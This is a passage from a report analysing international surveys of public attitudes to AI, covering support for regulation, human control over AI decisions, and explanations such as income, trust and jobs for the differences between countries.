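- whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

Respondents first rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7. In the experiment, they then chose one proposal from each pair. The table gives the average rating, followed by the effect of each feature on the chance that people chose a proposal, in percentage points.

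| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety, not innovation | Government, not firms | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| United States | 5.40 | +17 | +3 | 0 (unclear) |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14 | −3 (unclear) | +7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | 4.77 | +3 (unclear) | +2 (unclear) | +5 |
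| China | 5.59 | +1 (unclear) | +10 | −4 |

These effects understate how often people chose safety over innovation when they had to pick between the two. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. A rough calculation without these pairs suggests that people chose safety about 70% of the time in Britain, 65% in the United States, 53% in India and 51% in China, and about 61% across all seven countries.

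The Indian result is less certain than the others. Only 47% of Indian respondents passed a test of whether they had read a question to the end, and careless answers make any preference look weaker. The sample also included few Indians with little education, so the researchers weighted their answers heavily. Careless answers are less likely to explain the Chinese result, since 69% of respondents in China passed the test, more than in Britain or the United States.

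Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation and had the strongest preference for rules made by governments, but they hardly favoured safety over innovation. Many may see regulation as a way for the state to direct AI rather than slow it down. Government regulation is a form of human control, although it differs from having a person approve each decision an AI makes, so the results do not show that Chinese people want humans to have less control over AI. They suggest that Chinese respondents differ from others over who should have that control and what it is for.

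The preference for safety ranged only from 12 to 14 points across the workplace, policing and warfare. Views about who should make the rules varied more. On average, people had no clear preference between governments and firms for workplace AI, but preferred governments for policing and warfare. They favoured international rules most strongly for warfare, by five points.

People who saw AI as a risk, found its effects unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally favoured safety more strongly. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an "elite" of people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

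The experiment measured only what people want from regulation. No proposal varied how much an AI could decide by itself.

### Decisions about jobs, loans, prison and health

The most direct survey questions on AI decisions about individuals come from the United States. Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults online in July 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. About half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) would not allow AI any part.

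More respondents would let AI help without making the final decision (34% for hiring and 26% for parole) than would let it decide. Most of those who would accept AI in these decisions therefore want a human to make the final one. The survey did not use a probability sample, but so few respondents would let AI decide that a moderate error would not change this conclusion.

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Most still wanted a human to take part. Better performance alone might therefore not remove the demand for human control, although people may answer differently once they have used such a tool or face a long wait for a doctor.

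Most Americans also want human control over AI in general. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Pew found that 52% were mainly concerned about AI in daily life. If both figures are right, at least 28% of Americans want human control without being mainly concerned, which is more than half of the 48% who are not mainly concerned. The two polls used different samples, so this is a rough estimate.

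Few surveys deal directly with AI systems far more capable than people. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Because that danger comes from people, rules that keep humans in charge of AI would do little to calm the fear.

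### An algorithm in parliament

In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. About half of the Europeans surveyed supported the idea. About two-thirds of respondents in Spain and three-quarters in China supported it, while most in Britain and the United States opposed it. Younger Europeans were more likely to support it than older ones.

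Spaniards and Chinese people were also more accepting than Britons and Americans in the later results on military AI. But the question combined having fewer politicians with giving an algorithm power, so someone who despised parliament could have supported the proposal without much trust in the algorithm. The survey also measured opinion in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had talked to an AI that could discuss politics. Its results therefore don't show that half of Europeans would accept AI legislators now.

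### AI that acts for its users

People may be more willing to let AI make decisions that affect only themselves. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion that companies should prepare for customers who delegate more to AI.

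In the survey, 16% said that in the previous six months they had used an AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention. Eleven percent said they had let AI manage their finances or carry out banking tasks, 10% had let it buy products, and 9% had used a self-driving car or taxi. The last figure seems high for services available in a limited number of cities, so some respondents may have been thinking of driver assistance.

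EY also asked people whether, in various situations, they would prefer an AI that acts by itself, one that assists them, or no AI.

| Situation | AI acts by itself | AI assists | Would not use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming discounts | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Home security | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Navigating a vehicle | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| Financial investments | 14% | 53% | 33% |

People were least willing to let AI handle investments, where a mistake could be expensive. But even for discounts, more people wanted AI to help than to take over completely. Seven in ten respondents agreed that human oversight remains essential.

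EY divides the 23 markets into "pioneer", "transitional" and "lagging" ones. In pioneer markets, 24% of people had used autonomous AI, compared with 13% in transitional markets and 11% in lagging ones. Among AI users, the shares were about 26%, 16% and 14%, so the higher share of AI users in pioneer markets does not fully explain the difference. However, EY describes pioneer markets as those where people use AI more widely and more often, so people there could be expected to delegate more to it too. The report does not list the percentage for each country, which makes it hard to compare with other surveys.

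### Age, gender, education and party

Groups that are more optimistic about AI do not consistently want less control over it. Older people worry more about AI in most countries, and they support regulation more. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people aged 65 and over rated the need for regulation 0.60 points higher than those aged 18 to 34, with other characteristics held constant. Yet older people were more accepting of military AI than younger people with similar views on AI and on the use of force.

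**Women** are often less optimistic about AI than men, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no gender difference in support for regulation. Jungherr and colleagues found men slightly more supportive of military AI, by 0.10 points, but the difference was unclear for the autonomous weapon. Their model compares men and women who see equal benefits in AI, which leaves out any difference due to men's greater optimism, so the full gap may be larger.

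**Educated people** tend to be more optimistic about AI, but they also want more regulation. People with high education rated the need for it 0.66 points higher than people with low education. They were also less accepting of the autonomous weapon, though not of military AI as a whole. But the elite in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment cared less about putting safety before innovation. Some educated people may want clear rules that let AI develop rather than hold it back.

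**Party supporters** in the United States are the clearest example of groups whose optimism about AI has changed but who differ less over control. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, Republicans were the more confident group, by 56% to 44%, but 57% of them also wanted AI strictly regulated, only five points fewer than among Democrats. The two Republican figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of Republicans must have both had confidence in AI and wanted strict regulation.

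In the same survey, 48% of daily AI users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Rutgers does not report whether daily users were more willing to let AI make final decisions, and its published summary has no results by age, gender, education or religion.

There is even less evidence about **religion**. Neither the military survey nor the regulation experiment reports results separately for religious and non-religious people. Religious people tend to be slightly less optimistic about AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean they want more human control over it. Some might object to a machine judging people, while others might care more about whether those in charge of it share their values.

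### Whether optimists want less human control

Optimists about AI seem to want less human control in some respects. They are more willing to let AI act alone, and people who see AI as an opportunity put less weight on safety. But optimists are not much less likely to want AI regulated. Among Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting regulation was only 0.11.

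How countries compare also depends on what researchers ask. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements in Jungherr and colleagues' survey. The first column combines the four statements about AI's benefits.

| Country | AI will bring benefits | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control | We risk losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions |
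|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 5.49 | 4.20 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.71 | 5.11 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 6.09 | 5.19 |
| United States | 4.55 | 6.05 | 5.27 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 6.14 | 5.12 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 6.13 | 5.34 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 6.17 | 5.05 |
| France | 4.25 | 6.12 | 5.31 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 6.12 | 4.74 |

China and Taiwan were the most optimistic and agreed least that machines should never decide about life and death. Across all nine countries, the correlation between the first two columns is about −0.9, but it depends almost entirely on China and Taiwan, so it is weak evidence that optimistic countries want less human control. The other seven countries differ by at most 0.12 points on the statement about life and death, which could be due to chance, even though Spaniards were clearly more optimistic than Finns.

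The Chinese and Taiwanese averages are still well above the midpoint, so people there generally want human control over such decisions. They may agree less strongly partly because they avoid the ends of a scale, as Taiwanese students did in an earlier study of response styles. Fear of losing control also doesn't closely follow pessimism about AI. Finns saw the fewest benefits in AI but were the second least afraid of losing control over their lives, after the Chinese.

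Optimism about AI may partly explain why countries differ in what they would let it do. Respondents in China rated its benefits 0.99 points higher than respondents in Germany did. In Jungherr and colleagues' model, a difference of that size is associated with a rating about 0.5 points higher for the autonomous weapon. The actual gap in that rating was 0.83 points, so optimism could account for more than half of it, if optimism increases support and the Chinese and German answers are comparable.

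In the regulation experiment, countries that were more optimistic about AI in other polls also tended to have a weaker preference for safety. This preference was weakest in China and India and strong in Britain and the United States. But support for regulation itself was highest in China and lowest in India, even though many people in both countries are optimistic about AI.

People who trust their government may be comfortable with powerful AI because they expect officials to control it. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. But neither the military survey nor the regulation experiment included any Southeast Asian country or Nigeria, which is also among the most optimistic countries, so little is known about whether people in these countries would let AI make serious decisions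 by itself.

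## Explanations for the differences between countries

Researchers and pollsters have proposed several explanations for the gaps between countries, including national income, exposure to job loss, trust in government and attachment to the way things are. Trust in whoever regulates AI matches Pew's figures somewhat better than income does. But every explanation has large exceptions, and there are too few countries to separate one from another. Cultural models of the self, fiction about machines, optimism about science and the way pollsters collect answers may also explain part of the gaps.

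### National income and awareness of AI

People in rich countries might worry more about AI because they hear more about it, including its dangers. If so, concern should rise with national income, and within each country the people who have heard the most should worry the most.

People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's gross domestic product (GDP) per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In Kenya, where GDP per person is about $2,200, 12% had heard a lot, compared with 47% in the United States, where GDP per person is about $86,000.

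The link between awareness and worry is much weaker. A rough calculation from Pew's percentages for 25 countries gives a correlation of 0.36, which could be chance with so few countries. Concern also differed little by income. The median share of mainly concerned people was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Excluding people who gave no answer, who were more common in middle-income countries, changes these medians to 37% and 34%. The median share of mainly excited people was about 16% in both groups.

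Income plays a larger role in Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries. Lippert reports that concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in these countries also more often expect job losses. They worry more that AI will widen economic inequality, too, according to The News International. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, linked expecting job losses to having heard more about AI.

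Changes over time in the United States are consistent with this. Stanford HAI reports that between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 percentage points among those aged 18 to 29 and by 13 points among those aged 65 and over. Over the same period, the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 18 points in the younger group and by 11 points in the older one.

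Yet in many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more excited about it than other people there. The two findings are compatible if hearing about AI makes people expect job losses but also shows them benefits that outweigh those losses. In that case, awareness could explain why people in rich countries are pessimistic about jobs, but not why they are more worried overall.

The pattern by income is clearer in the Ipsos surveys. According to the Economics Observatory, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI in every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, which is about the level of Malaysia or Chile. People in many richer countries were more cautious, with Singapore the main exception. But Ipsos interviews people online, so its results probably overstate optimism in the poorer countries.

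The table shows 2025 figures for 12 countries, from least to most concerned. Ipsos did not cover Israel, Nigeria or Greece.

| Country | Mainly concerned (Pew) | Heard a lot about AI (Pew) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | Trust the US to regulate AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 21% | 55% | 46% | 58% |
| India | 19% | 14% | 89% | 65% | 64% |
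| Israel | 21% | 36% | 72% | – | 70% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 17% | 46% | – | 79% |
| Japan | 28% | 53% | 41% | 32% | 41% |
| Germany | 29% | 51% | 70% | 49% | 33% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 18% | 74% | 76% | 54% |
| Canada | 45% | 41% | 64% | 40% | 33% |
| Greece | 47% | 34% | 22% | – | 37% |
| Brazil | 48% | 22% | 36% | 48% | 35% |
| Australia | 49% | 44% | 65% | 46% | 30% |
| United States | 50% | 47% | 44% | 31% | 44% |

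People in rich countries generally worry more about AI. South Korea is an exception, perhaps because awareness is low there. Only 21% of South Koreans had heard a lot about AI, about the same as in Brazil. Low awareness does not explain the results in Japan and Germany, where more than half had heard a lot about AI but fewer than three in ten were mainly concerned. Israelis were also more aware of AI and less worried than people in the median country.

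Singapore is even harder to explain by income or awareness. It is one of the world's richest countries, and more than half of its people told Pew in 2026 that they had heard or read a lot about AI, according to АПН. Yet Singaporeans are among the most optimistic in the Ipsos surveys. Brazil is the opposite, a middle-income country with low awareness where about half the population is mainly concerned about AI.

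### Jobs and economic growth

People in rich countries may also worry more about AI because their jobs are more exposed to it. Earlier automation mostly replaced factory work, while generative AI can do office and service tasks, which make up more of the work in rich countries. People in poorer countries may instead see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for a shortage of skilled workers. The Economics Observatory takes these ideas from a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy. The study only suggested these explanations, which are hard to test.

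Job fears do not fully explain why some countries are more concerned about AI than others. In Australia and the United States, many people expect heavy job losses and concern about AI is high. South Koreans were as likely as Australians to expect job losses in 2026, yet more of them were excited about AI than concerned.

South Koreans' views on jobs also differ between surveys. In an Ipsos survey for Google, reported by Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in South Korea, Japan, Nigeria, Mexico, India and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. About two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected the opposite. The Ipsos and Pew surveys took place within about a year of each other, so the reversal in South Korea is probably due more to differences in wording or samples than to a change in opinion.

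Many South Koreans may accept job losses for the sake of progress. Ipsos also asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. In South Korea 70% chose advances, compared with 58% across all countries surveyed and 53% in the United States.

American opinion also shows that fear for jobs can grow with little change in general concern about AI. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share mainly concerned about AI in daily life rose only from 51% to 52%.

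Job fears do not always follow national income. In the 29-country survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed, worry about AI taking over jobs was highest in the Philippines, a middle-income country, and among the lowest in Finland, a rich one. The Philippines has a large call-centre industry, whose work AI can do unusually well, so this exposure might explain the country's high level of worry better than income does. But Filipinos were also the least comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery, which suggests a broader unease.

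**Recent growth** could make people optimistic if living standards have risen along with new technology in their lifetime. This would explain optimism in China, and perhaps in Singapore and South Korea, which went from poverty to wealth within two generations. It would also fit the concern in Greece, Italy and Brazil, where incomes have grown little since the early 2010s.

Economic growth does not consistently match attitudes to AI. Nigerians are positive about AI although their average income has fallen over the past decade. Australians are among the most worried people in the world after about 30 years of almost unbroken growth. Japan has grown slowly since the 1990s, but its people are less concerned than those of most rich countries. A direct test of whether growth affects attitudes would need to ask people how their own living standards have changed, because many may not have benefited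 from average growth.

### Trust in governments and regulators

People may worry less about AI if they trust their government to control it. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust was lowest in Greece and highest in India, where 71% had "a lot" of trust and another 18% had some. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

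Across the 25 countries, concern about AI tended to be lower where people had more trust in their own country to regulate it. A rough calculation gives a correlation of −0.51, which is stronger than the one between awareness and concern. Without India and Greece, the correlation with trust weakens to −0.35.

The same link exists among individuals in 19 countries, where Pew found that people excited about AI trusted regulators more than concerned people did. In South Korea, 66% of excited people trusted them, compared with 40% of concerned people. Outside the United States, the exceptions were India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey, where Pew found no clear difference. All five had below-average concern, so in some of the countries where few people are worried, trust in regulators does less to explain who is.

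Lower trust in their own country to regulate AI could account for about half of the gap in concern about AI between people in Greece and Germany. In Greece, 47% of people were mainly concerned and 22% trusted their country to regulate AI. In Germany, 29% were mainly concerned and 70% had this trust, including 56% of those who were mainly concerned. About 23% of Germans with this trust were therefore mainly concerned, compared with about 43% of other Germans. If only 22% of Germans had this trust and those two rates stayed the same, concern in Germany would rise to about 38%. This estimate assumes that distrust causes worry, but worry about AI could also make people doubt that anyone can regulate it.

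The same reasoning fails for other pairs of countries. Australians and Canadians trusted their own countries more than South Koreans trusted theirs, but many more of them were worried. People in Japan had little trust and little concern.

Estimates of how much people trust their government to regulate AI also differ between surveys. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, which asked about regulating AI "responsibly", trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), and lowest in the United States (31%). Trust was high in India and Indonesia in both the Ipsos and Pew surveys, but in Argentina it was 61% in the Ipsos survey and 33% in Pew's, and in Hungary it was 33% in the Ipsos survey and 56% in Pew's.

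Across the 21 countries in both surveys, Pew's and Ipsos's trust figures have a correlation of only about 0.3. In these countries, concern has a correlation of −0.48 with Pew's trust figures and −0.22 with Ipsos's. How important trust appears to be therefore depends partly on which pollster measured it.

#### Trusting or replacing institutions

People could favour AI because they trust their institutions or because they distrust them. Flanders and Nungsari call the first pathway "stewardship" and the second "substitution". A Singaporean might like the use of AI in tax collection because the tax office seems competent. Someone in a country with corrupt inspectors might like it because a program cannot take a bribe.

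Pew's results mostly support stewardship, the explanation that people are more optimistic about AI when they trust their institutions to manage it. Greece, Italy and Brazil all combined low trust in their institutions with high concern about AI. These countries would be keen on AI if optimism came mainly from substitution, meaning that people see AI as an alternative to institutions they distrust. Pew also reported no country where people excited about AI had less trust in their own country to regulate it than concerned people did.

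Substitution could still matter for particular uses of AI. Pew asked whether people trust their country to regulate AI, and someone who wants to replace corrupt officials with a program may well say no and still be excited about AI. Flanders and Nungsari note that the World Values Survey cannot be used to identify either pathway, because it has no question on whether people want AI to replace a particular institution.

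#### Trust in foreign regulators

Countries with more trust in the United States to regulate AI tend to be less concerned about AI. Across the 24 countries other than the United States, the correlation is about −0.58, at least as strong as the −0.50 for trust in one's own country. Trust in the United States was among the highest in Nigeria (79%), Israel (70%), India (64%) and South Korea (58%), which were also among the countries least concerned about AI. Many leading AI companies are American, so people who like the United States may be more inclined to like its products.

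The difference between these two correlations could easily be due to chance, and comparing enough pairs of figures will produce a strong correlation by luck. Turkey also combined low trust in the United States (23%) with low concern, and Americans distrust their own country far less than their worry about AI would suggest. But a similar pattern exists among individuals. In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned.

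People in some countries may instead trust China to regulate AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the European Union, according to The News International. In seven middle-income countries where Pew asked this question, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union. Fagan said opinions of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, which probably raised trust in it as a regulator.

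### Attachment to the status quo

Ipsos has proposed that people worry more about AI in countries that are protective of the way things are. A technology expected to change jobs, culture and institutions is a threat to people who are satisfied with them, while people who are dissatisfied have less to lose.

The Ipsos survey for Google offers a rough test, since a wish to protect affected industries is close to a wish to keep things as they are. Americans, Canadians, Australians and Italians chose protection more often than most, and were among the most concerned people in Pew's survey. Nigerians and South Koreans chose it least often and were among the least concerned. But Indians chose it most often of all (54%), and very few of them were mainly concerned.

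Across the 17 countries in both surveys, the correlation between preferring advances to protection and being concerned is about −0.33. Without India and South Africa, it would be −0.78. There is no good reason to exclude these two countries, and their effect shows that a few exceptions can make an explanation look much stronger or weaker.

Ipsos's explanation risks being circular, because a preference for protection from AI is partly an opinion of AI. A fairer test would ask people how they feel about change in general before mentioning AI. The closest evidence is Flanders and Nungsari's grouping of countries by values, and it does not support Ipsos's explanation. Among people with a view of AI, those in the religious-traditional countries were the most favourable. But traditional values may not be the same as satisfaction with the present, and many people in these countries might value tradition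 and still want faster economic change.

### Age, use of AI, media and the state

**Age structure** explains little, since even a large difference in it should change a country's level of concern by only about five points.

In Pew's 2026 survey, people aged 18 to 34 were more afraid of job losses than older people in Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, according to The News International. If this pattern also held between countries, those with younger populations would be more pessimistic about jobs, but the countries that expect the most losses are mostly older and richer.

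**Use of AI** might make people more comfortable with it. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of employees, people in countries where more employees used AI at work also tended to trust it more. Trust was high in countries such as India, China and Nigeria, but only 40 to 48% in most of Europe and North America. Employer support may partly explain this, since about 85 to 90% of respondents in India said their organisation supported AI strategy, training and responsible use. But the survey overrepresents educated, urban people in poorer countries, and Stanford HAI reports that among whole populations, use is higher in richer countries, where people tend to be less optimistic about AI.

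South Korea is an exception here too, as its employees reported some of the least support from employers for learning about AI. According to Microsoft figures cited by the Economics Observatory, fewer than 30% of people used AI in Denmark, about 35% in Britain and more than 60% in Singapore. Singaporeans are the most optimistic of the three, but YouGov found Danes much more likely than Britons to expect more benefits than drawbacks, although fewer of them used AI.

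**Media coverage** of AI could worry people in some countries and reassure them in others. The evidence is indirect because none of the international surveys measured each country's coverage in newspapers, on television or on social media. Researchers could test the idea by counting favourable and unfavourable stories in each country over several years and checking whether coverage changed before opinion did. Even then, editors may publish more alarming stories because their readers are already alarmed.

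**State promotion** of AI might explain optimism in China and Singapore, whose governments have made AI a national goal. If people take their views from those in power, supporters of the governing party should be more positive than its opponents. Pew found that in most countries, the governing party's supporters had more trust in their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had this trust in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office. But this measures trust in the government rather than optimism about AI. The British and American governments have also promoted AI, without winning over much of the public.

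### Comparing English-speaking countries with Western Europe

Comparing countries with similar incomes makes it easier to look for explanations other than income. Among nine rich countries, YouGov found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Spain and Italy are poorer than most of the others, but Denmark is richer than Britain and Canada, and its people are more positive about AI.

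The table shows simple averages of the national figures for eight of these countries in 2025. It leaves out Denmark, which neither Pew nor Ipsos covered.

| Measure | Australia, Britain, Canada and United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned about AI (Pew) | 46% | 38% |
| Heard a lot about AI (Pew) | 43% | 45% |
| Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | 58% | 52% |
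| Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | 39% | 49% |

Awareness does not explain the gap, since people in the two groups had heard about the same amount about AI. Trust explains it only if the Ipsos figures measure trust better than Pew's do. In Pew's data, people in the English-speaking countries had slightly more trust in their own regulators, so they would have been less worried if trust explained the gap.

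Age should also have had the opposite effect, because Germany, Italy and Spain have older populations than the four English-speaking countries. Use of AI was similar across the nine countries. Recent economic growth does not fit the pattern either, since the United States and Australia have grown much faster than Italy since 2008.

Expectations about work differ more clearly. In the English-speaking countries, 40% to 49% of people aged 18 to 29 were worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23% to 38% in the Western European countries. Stronger legal protection against dismissal in much of Western Europe might reassure young workers, but YouGov did not test this. Such protection also would not explain why Britons and Australians are more negative about AI's effects on culture and the news.

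The English-speaking countries share many news sources, films and online debates, which makes a common media culture a plausible cause. But the nine countries hardly differed in their fear of extinction, so this media culture would have to spread worry about work and culture without also spreading fear of extinction.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Countries that differ in income usually differ in many other ways. Compared with Nigerians, Canadians are on average richer, older and less religious, and they do more office work and hear more about AI. Any of these differences could explain why Canadians are more worried about it. A statistical model could help separate the effects, but the more closely two factors are correlated, the more countries researchers need data from.

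The effects of income and awareness are hard to separate because the two are strongly correlated across countries, at 0.81 in Pew's data. About two-thirds of the variation in awareness overlaps with income (0.81² ≈ 0.66), so only a third can help to distinguish their effects. With 25 countries, an estimate of awareness's separate effect would be about as precise as one from nine countries where the two were uncorrelated. Adding age, trust, religion and employment to the model would usually make the estimate even less precise.

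The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only 25 countries. A measured value of −0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8, so the explanation could be anything from nearly useless to very good. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats countries as independent cases. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States share a language and much of their history, so together they may provide little more evidence than one or two unrelated countries would.

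Survey methods also vary with income. In 2025, Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, but by telephone or online in every high-income country except Israel. Israel also had lower concern than every other high-income country except South Korea. Pew's data therefore cannot fully separate the effect of a country's lower income from the effect of interviewing people in person.

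The date of a survey can matter too. The survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed ran from late 2022 to early 2026, when American opinion changed sharply. Two countries surveyed at different times could have different results even if their opinions were the same on any given day. Timing seems to matter less in the World Values Survey, where fieldwork began in 2024 in 16 countries and in 2025 in eight. Flanders and Nungsari found almost no correlation (−0.08) between when a country's fieldwork began and how favourable its people were towards AI.

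Following the same countries over time would help test explanations based on national income, age structure and culture, because these change slowly. Concern in the United States rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, almost as much as the difference between the United States and the median country in 2025. None of these factors can explain such a sudden rise by itself. They might still explain why the arrival of ChatGPT alarmed Americans more than South Koreans, but checking this would require surveys from both countries before and after its release.

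### Multilevel studies and national culture

Only 5 to 7% of the variation that Bautista and colleagues measured lies between countries, so even if national income, trust and culture fully explained the differences between countries, 93 to 95% of the variation would remain unexplained. Their multilevel model, which separates differences between countries from differences within them, included no explanatory factors. The next step would be to add characteristics of individuals and then of countries, to see which ones reduce the differences between countries.

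The nine-country survey on military AI controlled for individual attitudes and found that they account for some of those differences between countries. This doesn't explain why more people in China than in Germany expect AI to bring benefits. A study of 20 countries by Wang (2025), which Flanders and Nungsari cite, also found that characteristics of both individuals and countries are related to attitudes.

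Bautista and colleagues' results are hard to explain with a single national characteristic. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars, but close to average on robotic surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with both driverless cars and robotic surgery. A general cause such as income or trust in government should affect all these answers similarly, whereas a country's health system or its experience with particular machines could affect only some of them.

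According to Flanders and Nungsari, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (a study combining the results of many earlier ones) found that national culture changes how strongly several factors affect people's attitudes to adopting AI and their intentions to use it. For example, finding AI useful might increase people's desire to use it more in one culture than in another. Such a difference would not show that people in either culture are more optimistic about AI, since two countries could have equally many optimists with different reasons for their views. People in a country could also be eager to use AI at work while thinking it bad for humanity.

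Flanders and Nungsari also warn that averages for national culture can hide large differences within a country. Even optimism about science was clearly linked to favourable views of AI in only some of their groups of countries. So there may be no single explanation for all countries, and a model that assumes the same effect everywhere could miss causes that matter in only some.
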